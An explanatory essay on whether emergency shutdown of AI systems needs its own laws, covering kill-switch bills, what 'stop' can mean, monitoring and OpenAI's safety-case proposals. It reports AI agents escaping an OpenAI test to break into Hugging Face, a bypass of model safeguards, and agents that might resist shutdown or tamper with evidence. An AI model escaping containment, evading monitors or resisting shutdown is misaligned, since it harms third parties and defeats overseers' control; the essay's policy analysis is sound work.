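# Emergency shutdown of AI systems as a separate subject of governance

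## What an emergency shutdown of an AI system is

An emergency shutdown of an AI system, popularly called a "kill switch", is a rapid halt of a running system that is causing, or is about to cause, serious harm. Lawmakers and researchers disagree about whether the ability to carry out such a halt needs its own rules, powers and tests or belongs within general AI safety and security. The question became practical in the summer of 2026. In June the US government ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, and Anthropic withdrew both from everyone. In July some AI agents (models connected to tools that let them take actions as well as produce text) escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) points out that no law made for AI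 governed either halt. The government relied on export controls, and Hugging Face relied on its own defences. Lawmakers then introduced kill-switch bills, one of them within days.

Factories had emergency shutdowns long before AI companies did. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) starts from refineries and chemical plants, where safety systems halt the process under hazardous conditions. It defines a kill switch as a means for an organisation to quickly shut down whatever processes it believes are contributing to a harmful event already under way. The definition used here is slightly wider. It also covers harm that an operator can see coming, since the operator will want the same switch in that case.

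A pause in AI development is different from an emergency shutdown. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that companies slow their development of more capable models, and the heads of several rival companies endorsed him the same day. Perez notes that such proposals leave open how anyone would stop a system already in operation. The ordinary retirement of an old model is also different from an emergency shutdown, since a company can plan it months ahead and warn its customers.

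### The parts of a deployed system

A deployed AI system has at least six parts, though people who talk about switching off "an AI" tend to picture one machine. One example of such a system is an agent that pays a company's invoices.

A trained AI model consists of weights, which are numbers stored on disk. They produce no output until somebody loads a copy onto inference servers, the computers that run the model. A popular model runs as many copies at once, and The Indian Express (2026) lists this among the obstacles to a kill switch, because the servers are spread across many data centres around the world, with backup systems designed to keep the model running through an outage.

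The servers output only text, so a separate program, which engineers call a harness or scaffold, carries out the actions. It sends the model the invoice and a list of available tools, then checks the output for a request in an agreed format, such as to look up a supplier or send an amount. The program carries out the request, returns the result to the model, and repeats the process until the job ends. To make a payment, it also needs credentials, meaning the passwords and digital keys that the bank will accept. The arrangement also involves users, who set the tasks, and downstream services, which are the bank, the accounting software, and any other product that depends on what the agent does.

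These parts rarely have one owner. The developer usually holds the weights, a cloud company may own the servers, the customer may run the harness and issue the credentials, and the bank decides which credentials to accept. So the person who wants to halt the system may not control the part that has to be stopped. Feldgoise and colleagues note that, for kill switches in general, whoever has technical control may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. The developer of an open-weight model doesn't control even the weights, because anyone can download them and, with enough computing power, start the model again.

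Perez concludes that stopping an AI system at one point may leave its activity running elsewhere. If the invoice agent has set up a weekly transfer, the bank will keep making the payments even after the developer shuts down all of its own servers. Hugging Face had the reverse problem in July. It could stop the intrusion only on its own systems, because it did not know whose agents were involved.

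### What "stop" can mean

Given those parts, "stop" can refer to at least six different acts.

| Act | What ends | What can carry on | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| End inference | All output from the servers in question | Programs the agent has already started; copies of the model elsewhere | Restart the servers |
| Cut access | Requests from chosen users, accounts or regions | The model, for everyone else | Restore the accounts |
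| Revoke an agent's permissions | The agent's use of a mailbox, database or payment system | The model's text output; any credentials the agent has copied or created | Issue new credentials |
| Halt training | Further changes to the weights | Earlier versions already in service | Resume from the last saved version |
| Power down hardware | Everything on those machines, including unrelated work | The same model on other machines | Restore power and repair whatever the sudden loss broke |
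| Delete weights | That copy of the model | Every other copy | Restore a backup or train again |

Proposals differ in which of these they cover. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to keep the technical capability to stop inference, terminate user access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and "shut down" the technology. The bill does not define "shut down," and its list does not include halting training. A plan that California published in November 2026 does cover training. Companies would prepare to halt training runs, disable agents, and restrict access, according to *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, a summary of the plan in the Arabic newspaper Al Bayan. The difference matters because a company can stop serving a model to customers and continue training it.

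The right shutdown measure depends on the incident. Feldgoise and colleagues contrast a criminal who misuses a commercial model with an agent that has escaped its test environment without its operator noticing. For the criminal, blocking a network address or restricting access to the model may be enough. Stopping the escaped agent may require several broader measures at once, with more coordination between the people who control them. Broader measures also cause more disruption. Disconnecting one chip disrupts very little, while disconnecting a data centre also stops everyone else's work there.

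### Temporary or permanent, partial or full

Most current proposals describe a temporary halt. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, a company that received a shutdown order would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the automatic records of what the system did) rather than delete them. Under California's plan, officials would rescind a shutdown order once the imminent danger had passed, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. In the June episode, the nearest thing to a real example, Anthropic restored access in stages and had its public model back in service worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after withdrawing it.

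Deletion is a poor emergency measure, although it sounds safer because it sounds final. It destroys the evidence that investigators would need to reconstruct what the system did and why, and it does nothing about copies on other people's machines. Al Bayan reports that the California plan acknowledges that it is difficult to disable models already running on independent outside servers. Deletion may still make sense after the emergency, once somebody has studied the model and decided that nobody should run it again.

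Graduated intervention means taking a step short of full shutdown. Officials writing rules under the House bill would have to consider measures such as slowing inference, reducing the system's computing power, disabling one capability, and moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version of the model. For the invoice agent, this might mean letting it keep reading invoices but blocking it from paying them.

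Partial measures work only if the controls for them have already been built, so officials who want that option in an emergency have to ask for it well in advance. The June order applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no means of sorting its users by nationality and could comply only by cutting off all of them.

Halting a system can itself do harm. Engineers therefore speak of a safe state, the condition in which a halted system, and whatever depends on it, does no further harm. The European Union's AI Act, a general law on AI, calls for a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings a high-risk system to a halt in a safe state. The invoice agent is in a safe state if no payment is half made and no scheduled transfer is waiting to go out. The company still has to pay its suppliers, so it also needs a fallback plan, which sets out how essential work will continue after the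 halt and how the system will be restarted. The plan might have two clerks pay the urgent bills from a list.

### Four senses of "separate"

Someone who wants emergency shutdown to be a separate subject of governance may be asking for any of four things.

- A separate heading in a framework or standard. Engineers then have to write something under it, and auditors have something to check. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has such an entry in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, under the label MANAGE 2.4.
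- A separate duty to be able to stop. A law, or a company's own public commitment, obliges the company to keep a working means of halting its system. California's SB 1047, a bill of 2024, would have put this duty on developers of the largest models.
- A separate public power to order a stop. A government body or a court can require a halt even when the company disagrees. The AI Kill Switch Act would give this power to the Secretary of Homeland Security.
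- A separate statute or agency. Shutdown gets a law of its own, or AI gets a regulator of its own with shutdown among its tasks. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, which, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, could order dangerous systems disconnected from the internet, modified or made inoperative.

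A person can accept one of these and reject another without contradiction, and people do. The EU AI Act includes a duty to build in a way to stop the system, but only as one item in an article on human oversight, within a long statute that covers many other subjects. Someone could think that duty is essential and still see no point in a separate shutdown statute.

The AI Kill Switch Act would make emergency shutdown a less separate subject of governance than its name suggests. It would add one section to the Homeland Security Act of 2002 and assign the work to an existing agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Within that section, shutdown has its own heading, under which the agency would publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down, as well as a duty and a public power. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company operating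 the system would carry out any order itself, and the government would have no direct access to its servers.

Some opponents of the bill do not object to off switches. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) accepts that companies may sometimes need to shut down their own systems. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told the magazine that the July breach raised legitimate security concerns but did not make a "preemptive government-mandated kill switch" the right answer. On this view, shutdown is good engineering practice and may even deserve its own heading in a company's safety plan, but it should not be a legal duty or a public power.

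Anthropic took a different position in June. It disputed the government's order but accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided that it did so through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Either the duty or the power can also exist without the other. Under a duty alone, a company must have a working switch but decides for itself when to use it. If the government has only the power to order a shutdown, it can issue an order that nobody can carry out precisely, which is roughly what happened in June. California's plan would combine the two. Developers would have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down, and the state could step in when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.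 Much of the argument is about the public power. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complain that the push for kill switches leaves unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified.

A new AI agency need not treat shutdown as a separate subject. The department in the Sanders–Casar bill would set safety requirements, inspect models and approve them before release, and shutdown orders would be one of its several tools. A supporter of the bill could want a dedicated AI regulator and still consider shutdown part of general AI safety.

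### The debate so far

- 29 September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoes SB 1047.
- June and July 2026: the order to Anthropic, then the Hugging Face breach.
- 23 July: Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduce the AI Kill Switch Act.
- 18 September: Newsom orders work on a kill switch, reviving an idea from the bill he vetoed, as Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reports.
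- 23 September: Sanders announces his bill with Casar.
- 18 November: the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) sets out the state's plan, which needs legislation to take effect.
- 26 November: Lieu's bill is still in committee, and he wants it passed before this Congress ends, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).
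- 1 December: Democrats have won both chambers of Congress, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, find the shape of their AI effort unclear and think the states may move faster.
- 7 December: California's legislators return and can propose new bills.

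## The case for governing shutdown separately

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, makes the fullest argument for governing emergency shutdown separately. He thinks the phrase "kill switch" has wrongly led lawmakers to focus on a device, which engineers can design, rather than on how people use it to stop a system. That requires rules about who may use the device and when, and he argues that hardly anybody has written them for AI. By his count, only seven of forty AI governance instruments contain a binding requirement to stop anything, and nothing stopped the system in about four-fifths of the 1,213 AI incidents he analysed.

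### Four questions about any stop

Perez breaks the subject into four questions. What can anyone stop, at which point in the system, how fast, and with what collateral harm? Who may stop it, and against whose objection? How much evidence is enough to justify stopping it? When people disagree about the evidence, whose knowledge counts?

In the June dispute between Anthropic and the US government, only the question of what could be stopped had even a rough answer. Anthropic could cut off access to its models, but not by nationality. The government pointed to a demonstrated bypass of the safeguards on Fable 5, the public model, but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. The two sides disagreed about who should hold shutdown authority,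 whether a known bypass justified withdrawing a service with hundreds of millions of users, and who should have the last word on the model's safety. Perez regards the last disagreement as the heart of the dispute. No statute set out how to settle it. Full access came back only after Anthropic had trained a classifier, a program that screens requests, to block the bypass.

A stop can fail on one of these questions even when the others have good answers. Perez imagines an agent that lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child. The danger is obvious and turning the oven off would be easy, but the child has no account, so the system won't accept her command. He also describes an assistant that drifts beyond its task one reasonable step at a time. Its owner has the right to stop it, but no single step justifies doing so. And he cites a real agent that shut itself down,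 deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. The shutdown itself worked, but the person who ordered it had no authority to do so. A more reliable switch would not have helped in the last two cases.

### Why not leave it to human oversight?

Lawmakers who consider shutdown at all tend to treat it as part of human oversight, the principle that a person should supervise an automated system and be able to intervene. The EU AI Act does this. Perez thinks this is the wrong category, because he sees shutdown as narrower than oversight in one respect and broader in another.

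Emergency shutdown covers less than oversight because people use it only as a last resort, when ordinary supervision has failed. Oversight includes everything a supervisor does day to day, such as reading the outputs and correcting a bad recommendation.

Shutdown covers more than human oversight because a system can stop without any human taking part. Perez gives the example of flight-control software that can take control of an aircraft away from its crew. An AI system could likewise halt itself and call a person afterwards. Someone who starts from oversight has little to say about such a design and will tend to make a person responsible for stopping the system, a job people do badly. People defer to machines that are wrong, and their attention fades when they watch a process that rarely needs them, as they would while waiting to press an emergency stop. Perez cites a study by Ben Green,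 who examined forty-one policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that they legitimize the algorithms by relying on a check that people cannot perform.

Two works come closest to the inquiry he wants, and he thinks neither carries it out.

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) asks what purpose lawmakers have in mind when they require a human in an automated process. It mainly criticizes the assumption that adding a person to a machine yields the strengths of both, which it calls the MABA-MABA trap, after "men are better at" and "machines are better at". It argues that the combination often yields the weaknesses of both, plus some new ones. It cites sixteen cases in which Tesla's Autopilot switched itself off less than one second before a crash, nominally leaving the driver in charge. The paper lists nine roles a human might play, including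 correcting errors, slowing things down and being someone the public can hold accountable, and urges lawmakers to specify which they want. Perez objects that it mentions halting the machine only in passing, as one of many things an overseer should be able to do.

That seems fair as far as it goes, and the definition that Crootof and colleagues use widens the gap further. Their "human in the loop" is a person involved in a particular decision, such as a doctor who consults a diagnostic program about one patient. Switching off a system in the middle of thousands of decisions is a different sort of act. But they chose the narrow definition to match how lawmakers think, and they go on to criticise it. They advise settling what the person is there to do, then designing the alerts and the time to respond around that job. Anyone who applied this advice to stopping the machine would soon be asking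 most of Perez's four questions. Perez has therefore shown that writers on oversight neglected shutdown, but not that they would need a new field to deal with it, except in the case of a machine that stops itself, which a theory of human roles can't easily cover.

Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, starts instead from agency law, the rules for people who act on behalf of others. He takes from it three old problems that also arise with AI: the agent often knows more than the person who hired it, the instructions always leave gaps, and the agent may be serving someone else. For example, a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform leaves it to choose the platform, the customers and the sales methods.

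Perez notes that Kolt lists termination first among ways to enforce the rules, but mainly observes that it may not work. Shutting an agent down may be "costly or impractical" where the stakes are high, and the agent may resist. Kolt also quotes the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's warning that AI agents may end up like space junk unless somebody settles "under what authority to turn them off". Perez objects that Kolt doesn't pursue this warning.

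Kolt's approach helps with the question of evidence. If, as Kolt argues, users often can't tell even afterwards whether an agent did its job properly, they are badly placed to judge when to stop it. The approach helps less with the question of authority, because the three problems all concern what an agent owes to the person it works for. In July, it was Hugging Face that had to stop OpenAI's agents, though it had no relationship with them.

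### The sponsors' argument

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, the sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act, say that no current rule requires developers of the most powerful models to keep a working means of intervention in case a system starts to behave dangerously (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*, 2026). Some companies may have one anyway, but nobody outside the company can rely on it, and a company that lets it deteriorate breaks no law.

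The sponsors also say that in June the Department of Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law" because it had nothing better. Lieu wants officials to have clear authority and a clear process, so that the next such order does not have to rely on an unrelated statute. Anthropic's complaint in June was also about process, so the company and Lieu are closer on this point than one might expect.

Perez reads American law much as the sponsors do. But the July breach fits their case less well than they suggest. Rep. Ted Lieu's office presents the bill as an answer to the problems both incidents caused. Broadband Breakfast points out, however, that the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The July breach began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released, so a duty with those limits might not have applied to it. Better drafting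 could fix this, and would need to, because companies will presumably keep testing their most dangerous models before releasing them.

The sponsors also cite an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported a requirement of this kind. Their announcement omits the question's wording and the sample size. Few people are likely to oppose an off-switch in the abstract, and the poll is little evidence of how they would feel if a service they use were shut down.

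Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, a group that backs the bill, adds a commercial argument. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," he says in the announcement from Lieu's office. On this argument, developers who can shut down their agents will release them sooner and win customers in markets where mistakes are serious. A hospital, for example, might prefer an agent it knows it can stop. The argument supports requiring developers to be able to shut down their agents better than it supports letting the government order a shutdown, because foreign customers may not want agents that Washington can stop. The day before the bill was introduced, Reuters reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on US technology, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

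### Building the capacity in advance

A company can't build a shutdown mechanism during an emergency. In June, Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down, according to an Axios report that Perez cites. That was too little time to start determining the nationality of hundreds of millions of users.

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) make the general version of this argument in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation concerned that AI could cause human extinction. Most of their paper is about a halt to dangerous AI development that governments would plan and negotiate together. In an appendix, they treat emergency shutdown as a distinct capacity, the ability to shut down a dangerous system quickly, for instance by closing a data centre where a rogue AI is running.

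They hold that governments must develop the infrastructure for a halt before they need it, and that waiting makes the job harder. Much of the equipment doesn't exist yet. They compared five plans for halting or restricting AI and found that most rely on at least some tools for which nobody has a working prototype. Delay also gives a dangerous system time to spread. They consider it relatively straightforward to shut down such a system while it remains inside data centres, but are unsure that anyone could do so once copies are running on large numbers of personal computers. Officials who wait for proof that they need a way to shut systems down may get that proof too late for a shutdown to work.

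Barnett and colleagues suspect that governments may not be worried enough to consider a halt until there is an emergency. By then it would be too late to do the engineering that a halt requires.

They also answer readers who dislike the idea of governments acquiring such powers. They concede that their measures would significantly expand international authority over AI development. But they argue that controlling a dangerous system after its release would take far more invasive measures, if it were possible at all, so limited oversight now may avoid the need for much more later. This is plausible for the chips and data centres they mostly have in mind, but it depends on governments being content with limited oversight, which the paper gives no particular reason to expect.

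Any argument for preparing early has a weak point, because somebody has to guess what to prepare. An engineer asked to design an emergency stop is unlikely to think first of sorting users by nationality. Barnett and colleagues describe their ratings of what each plan needs as preliminary. Still, correcting the details of an existing system is easier than starting with nothing. A company that could already cut off users by account, region and type of request would have had something to adapt in those 90 minutes.

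Perez uses a similar argument against people who prefer to slow AI development. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who held that accidents are a normal feature of systems whose parts are complex and tightly connected. On that view, slower development may reduce the number of failures, but some will still happen, and somebody will have to stop the system when they do.

### The argument from independence

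All of this assumes that the stop will still work after prevention has failed, which was a safer assumption with older machines. Perez observes that the law has always had to deal with people who resist being stopped, but that the machines themselves did not resist. When Volkswagen's diesel cars cheated on emissions tests, for example, managers and engineers were behind the scheme. A capable AI agent might itself work against the means of halting it, or tamper with the evidence that would justify a halt, so the failure that makes a stop necessary may also prevent it.

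Some simple arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose that prevention, meaning all the training, testing and containment that should keep a system out of trouble, fails with probability *p*. Suppose that the emergency stop fails for reasons of its own with probability *q*. And suppose that in a share *b* of the cases where prevention fails, the same cause has also disabled the stop. An agent that has got hold of an administrator's password, for example, may be able both to leave its test environment and to turn off the program that monitors it. In that share of cases the stop is certain to fail. In the rest, a share of 1 − *b*, it fails with its usual probability *q*. The probability that prevention and the stop both fail is therefore:

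*p*[*b* + (1 − *b*)*q*]

The values *p* = 0.01 and *q* = 0.1 are purely illustrative, and real values could be very different. If the stop is fully independent of prevention, *b* is 0 and both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. If one prevention failure in five also disables the stop, *b* is 0.2 and that probability is 0.01 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.0028, almost three times as high.

If engineers perfect the switch, so that *q* falls to 0, but leave the shared weakness in place, the probability of a double failure is still 0.002, twice what it was with the mediocre but independent switch. If every failure of prevention also disables the stop, *b* is 1 and the probability is back to 0.01, the same as with no switch.

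Stopping a model by telling it to stop comes close to this worst case, because it depends on a misbehaving model to obey. Perez therefore wants both the stop and the check on whether an order is genuine to run on controls that the agent cannot alter or disable. He has some reason to think engineers can do this, because a model acts only through ordinary software, and whoever controls that software can revoke a password or cut a connection regardless of what the model produces.

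The July breach was stopped by a means that did not depend on the prevention that had failed. Hugging Face's defences did not need OpenAI to notice anything, and by Perez's account OpenAI took another four days to trace the intrusion to its own agents. This was lucky, because nobody had designed Hugging Face's security team to be OpenAI's emergency stop, and we can't estimate from one case how large *b* usually is.

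The shared cause may also be a person. If the executive who let a model pass its tests also decides whether to withdraw it, one misjudgement can defeat both safeguards. Perez adds that whoever profits from a running system may lack the incentive to interrupt it. This is probably the strongest argument from the arithmetic for letting a government agency order a shutdown, since the agency doesn't lose revenue when the system goes off. But the agency may know only what the company tells it. Then a company that misreads the danger will pass its mistake on to the agency, and *b* will stay high even when the agency makes the decision.

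The calculation holds *p* fixed. But if companies take more risks because they trust the stop, as Beall's remark about brakes implies they might, prevention will fail more often. With *b* at 0.2, the stop cuts the chance of disaster to 28% of what it would otherwise be, so prevention would have to fail about 3.6 times as often to cancel the benefit. That is a large increase, but not an absurd one if companies start putting agents where they would not have dared to before.

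The arithmetic supports technical independence, meaning that the stop should have its own controls, passwords and monitoring, which keep working if the system they guard goes down. It does not show that shutdown needs its own statute, since a general AI safety law could require an independent stop in a single sentence, and a careful company could build one with no law at all. A dedicated kill-switch statute would do little good if it let companies run the switch on the same servers, and behind the same passwords, as everything else. Perez wants much more than independence, including a legal duty to keep a means of stopping at each point where someone can halt an agent, and an emergency public power over the companies that run the infrastructure. Those proposals have to rest on his four questions instead of the arithmetic.

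## The case against a separate category

People reject a separate category for emergency shutdown for very different reasons. Some want every AI company to have a working stop, but would put the requirement inside general safety and security rules because a stop can't do much by itself. Others oppose any government-mandated kill switch, including one required by a broader law.

### What a stop depends on

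Even a perfect off switch is of little use to a company if any of several other safeguards is missing. Suppose the invoice agent starts paying a fraudster. Before anyone can usefully switch it off, somebody has to notice, which takes monitoring, and then find out which agent is responsible and whose credentials it is using, which takes good records and people who can investigate an incident. The company also needs security, because the shutdown will fail if the fraudster has already copied the credentials to another machine.

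In July, OpenAI did not know that its own agents were breaking into Hugging Face, so it had no reason to use any shutdown switch it had. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its newer monitoring system, which raised an alert at a point in the recording more than 30 hours before the breach, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI ran this test itself, on an incident it had already studied, so the system may not detect an unfamiliar escape as quickly.

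AI researchers already tend to group stopping with monitoring. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets out research priorities for AI safety after a conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries. It defines control as monitoring a system and intervening where needed, often in a feedback loop, as a thermostat reads the temperature and adjusts the heating. It lists four conventional ways to intervene: off-switches, hardware that can block or halt a job, protocols that replace a harmful output with a safe one, and preparation for incidents. Hardware is also on its list of monitoring methods, since a chip that can report what it is running might also be able to refuse to run it.

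This is weaker support for a shared rulebook than it looks. Song and colleagues excluded policy research from their scope, so they were not advising legislators on how to organise the law. They also gave off-switches their own entry, which makes them "separate" in the weakest of the four senses.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make the argument more directly in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a conceptual analysis without data. They think switching a system off works well when it runs on known infrastructure, but that it depends on people spotting the danger in time, tracing it to components they can reach, and interrupting those components without creating a greater hazard. They therefore consider a shutdown mechanism "most useful when it forms part of a wider intervention plan". The plan has to identify what to stop, who can authorise the stop, how other components will respond and which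 functions must continue by other means.

They go on to list six things that affect whether people can intervene:

- whether they can trace the dangerous process
- whether they can observe what it is doing
- whether someone has effective authority to act
- whether they can isolate the right components
- how heavily important functions depend on the system
- whether an independent fallback exists

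Only tracing and observing, of the items on the list, belong to monitoring. The rest concern the stop itself, the authority to use it and what happens afterwards, which is close to what Perez wants lawmakers to study. Sienicki and Sienicki use a separate symbol for the capacity to intervene to distinguish it from the broader capacity to control AI. A legislator could use their "wider plan" as the outline of a shutdown statute.

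### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI's proposal, the most detailed version of the integrated approach, borrows the safety case from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and incident investigation. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and concedes that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation will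 be hard.

OpenAI's planned technical safeguards combine alignment training (teaching the model to act as its developers intend), containment and monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The emergency stop is part of the monitoring. A priority alert would page someone on call and automatically pause the affected training run before it did harm. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, adds that a run should also pause if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run.

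This is a sensible way to design a pause, since a pause depends on the alert before it and needs an investigation after it. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi was unsure the proposal would be enough, but thought that fully implementing it would put developers far ahead of where they are now.

However, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company, so they would not apply to the invoice agent. Because everyone with a veto works for the developer, the proposal also does little to address the worry that the developer itself will refuse to stop.

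OpenAI described a broader approach in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The company now uses four layers of protection across training and deployment, so that if one fails, the others can limit the harm or alert staff to intervene. It says it learned from the July breach not to rely on sandboxing (isolating a model from other systems) as its only means of containment.

OpenAI has acknowledged that models become harder to monitor as they become more capable, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). An emergency stop that can act only on a monitor's alert would therefore become less reliable as the models become more dangerous.

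### Does dependence require a shared rulebook?

Emergency shutdown depends on monitoring, but that does not show that the same rules must govern both. The two sets of rules might only need to be coordinated. A fire brigade depends on smoke alarms, yet one law can require alarms in buildings while another gives firefighters the power to break down a door. Those laws have to fit together at a few points, such as who receives the call.

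OpenAI's practice suggests how that could work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that, under measures announced in August, the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after a concern surfaces. When the alert concerns a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. Because the rule needs nothing from monitoring except an alert that nobody has cleared, a regulator could write the same rule without describing the monitors.

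A rule that pauses any activity whose serious alert staff don't clear in time could have very different effects if the monitors changed, even with the same wording. At a hypothetical company, monitors raise 100 serious alerts a day and staff can clear 90 of them in time, so the rule pauses ten activities. If the company switches to more sensitive monitors that raise 500 alerts a day, and staff can still clear only 90, the rule pauses 410. The company would soon ask for a weaker rule or make the monitors less sensitive.

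A company might also spend less on monitoring. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's monitoring system adds an estimated 20% to the inference computing it monitors. A duty to stop whatever the monitors flag would not prevent such cuts, because it has no effect when the monitors flag nothing.

A company with excellent monitoring can wait and use a narrow stop, while a company with poor monitoring should stop early and broadly. A safety case can account for this trade-off in a way that a fixed shutdown rule can't, which is a better argument for integration than the mere fact that shutdown depends on monitoring. But lawmakers could also handle the trade-off by tying the trigger for a stop to how well the monitors perform in tests, which would require the people who enforce the shutdown and monitoring rules to share results.

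Some stops don't need monitoring. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that automated limits can act on a warning sign before anyone understands the problem, and that some safeguards work without detecting a specific danger. If the invoice agent's credentials expire every evening unless a clerk renews them, the agent will stop even if nobody has noticed the fraud. Someone outside the company may also raise the alarm, as the victim did in July.

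Companies have begun to sell emergency shutdown as a separate product. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes "Agent Kill Switch", from Salesforce's MuleSoft, which lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. It blocks the credentials the agent needs, and the vendor claims that the stop order works even if the agent tries to evade it. The operator can use the switch whether the warning came from a monitor, a customer or a court.

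Because shutdown depends on monitoring, the rules for the two need detailed coordination. A law that required a halt within ten minutes would make little sense for a company whose monitors may take thirty minutes to raise an alert. A realistic drill would have to start with the alert and end with the system in a safe state. This need for coordination counts against a stand-alone statute or specialist agency that dealt with shutdown and ignored related safety measures. A general safety law could still contain a separate heading for shutdown, a duty to be able to stop a system, and a public power to order a shutdown.

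Under a single rulebook, a company might try to meet the monitoring and shutdown requirements with one system, and the shutdown mechanism would then no longer be independent of the monitor. An integrated law would have to explicitly prohibit this.

### Would a mandate make companies less careful?

Adam Thierer's objections apply to a shutdown mandate wherever lawmakers put it. He told Reason that regulation can create a "lowest common denominator" standard and "a sort of false baseline of safety", where companies meet the government's requirements and stop there instead of competing to be safer.

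A federal standard for shutdown switches could discourage companies from building better ones. Once a company can tell customers that its switch meets the standard, a better switch may win it few extra sales. But this is an argument against any duty to be able to shut a system down, including one inside a general AI safety law. It would also apply to mandatory brakes in cars, so it can't settle the matter without evidence about how AI companies behave when nobody regulates them.

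OpenAI has supplied a little of that evidence, and it does not support Thierer's argument. According to InfoCom, OpenAI says that pausing work on its most capable models hurt its competitive position, and that it paused without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. Its leaders want common standards partly so that more cautious companies do not fall behind. If competition reliably rewarded safety, they would have less reason to ask for them. OpenAI may have other motives, since an established company can often afford to meet a standard more easily than a new rival can. Its proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the standards and what governments would do.

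A rule that requires developers to show an outside inspector that they can halt a system is harder to satisfy with a token effort than one that only requires them to have a kill switch. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, leaned towards the first kind of rule in an interview with the BBC. He said that most laboratories have ways to shut their systems down but that politicians may need to make them mandatory, and he asked whether a third party could verify them, according to HuffPost Greece's *«Kill switch» για την ΑΙ*. Clark wanted the details settled as part of a wider debate on AI policy, so he does not clearly support a separate statute.

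Thierer also worries about foreign competition. He points out that American law doesn't govern Chinese systems, so a mandate could put American developers at a disadvantage. His example is commercial drones, for which the United States required years of approvals and paperwork, while China was more permissive and came to dominate the market.

The example poorly fits a duty to be able to stop, which need not delay a product's release once the company has built the switch. It fits the department in the Sanders–Casar bill much better, since that department would have to approve models before release. But a national switch does have only a national reach. Hale (2026) reports in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that the British government rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September. The quotation in that title, which ends "created in the US", expresses the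 same worry from the British side. Supporters can reply that a switch would still work on the systems within its reach, and that in July both the agents and the company running them were American.

### Would it stop a real intrusion?

Thierer thinks it "very unlikely" that the government could use the AI Kill Switch Act to resolve a cyber intrusion immediately. The July breach supports him. The Secretary of Homeland Security can't order a company to halt its agents before anyone knows whose agents they are, and by the time OpenAI worked that out, Hugging Face had dealt with the intrusion.

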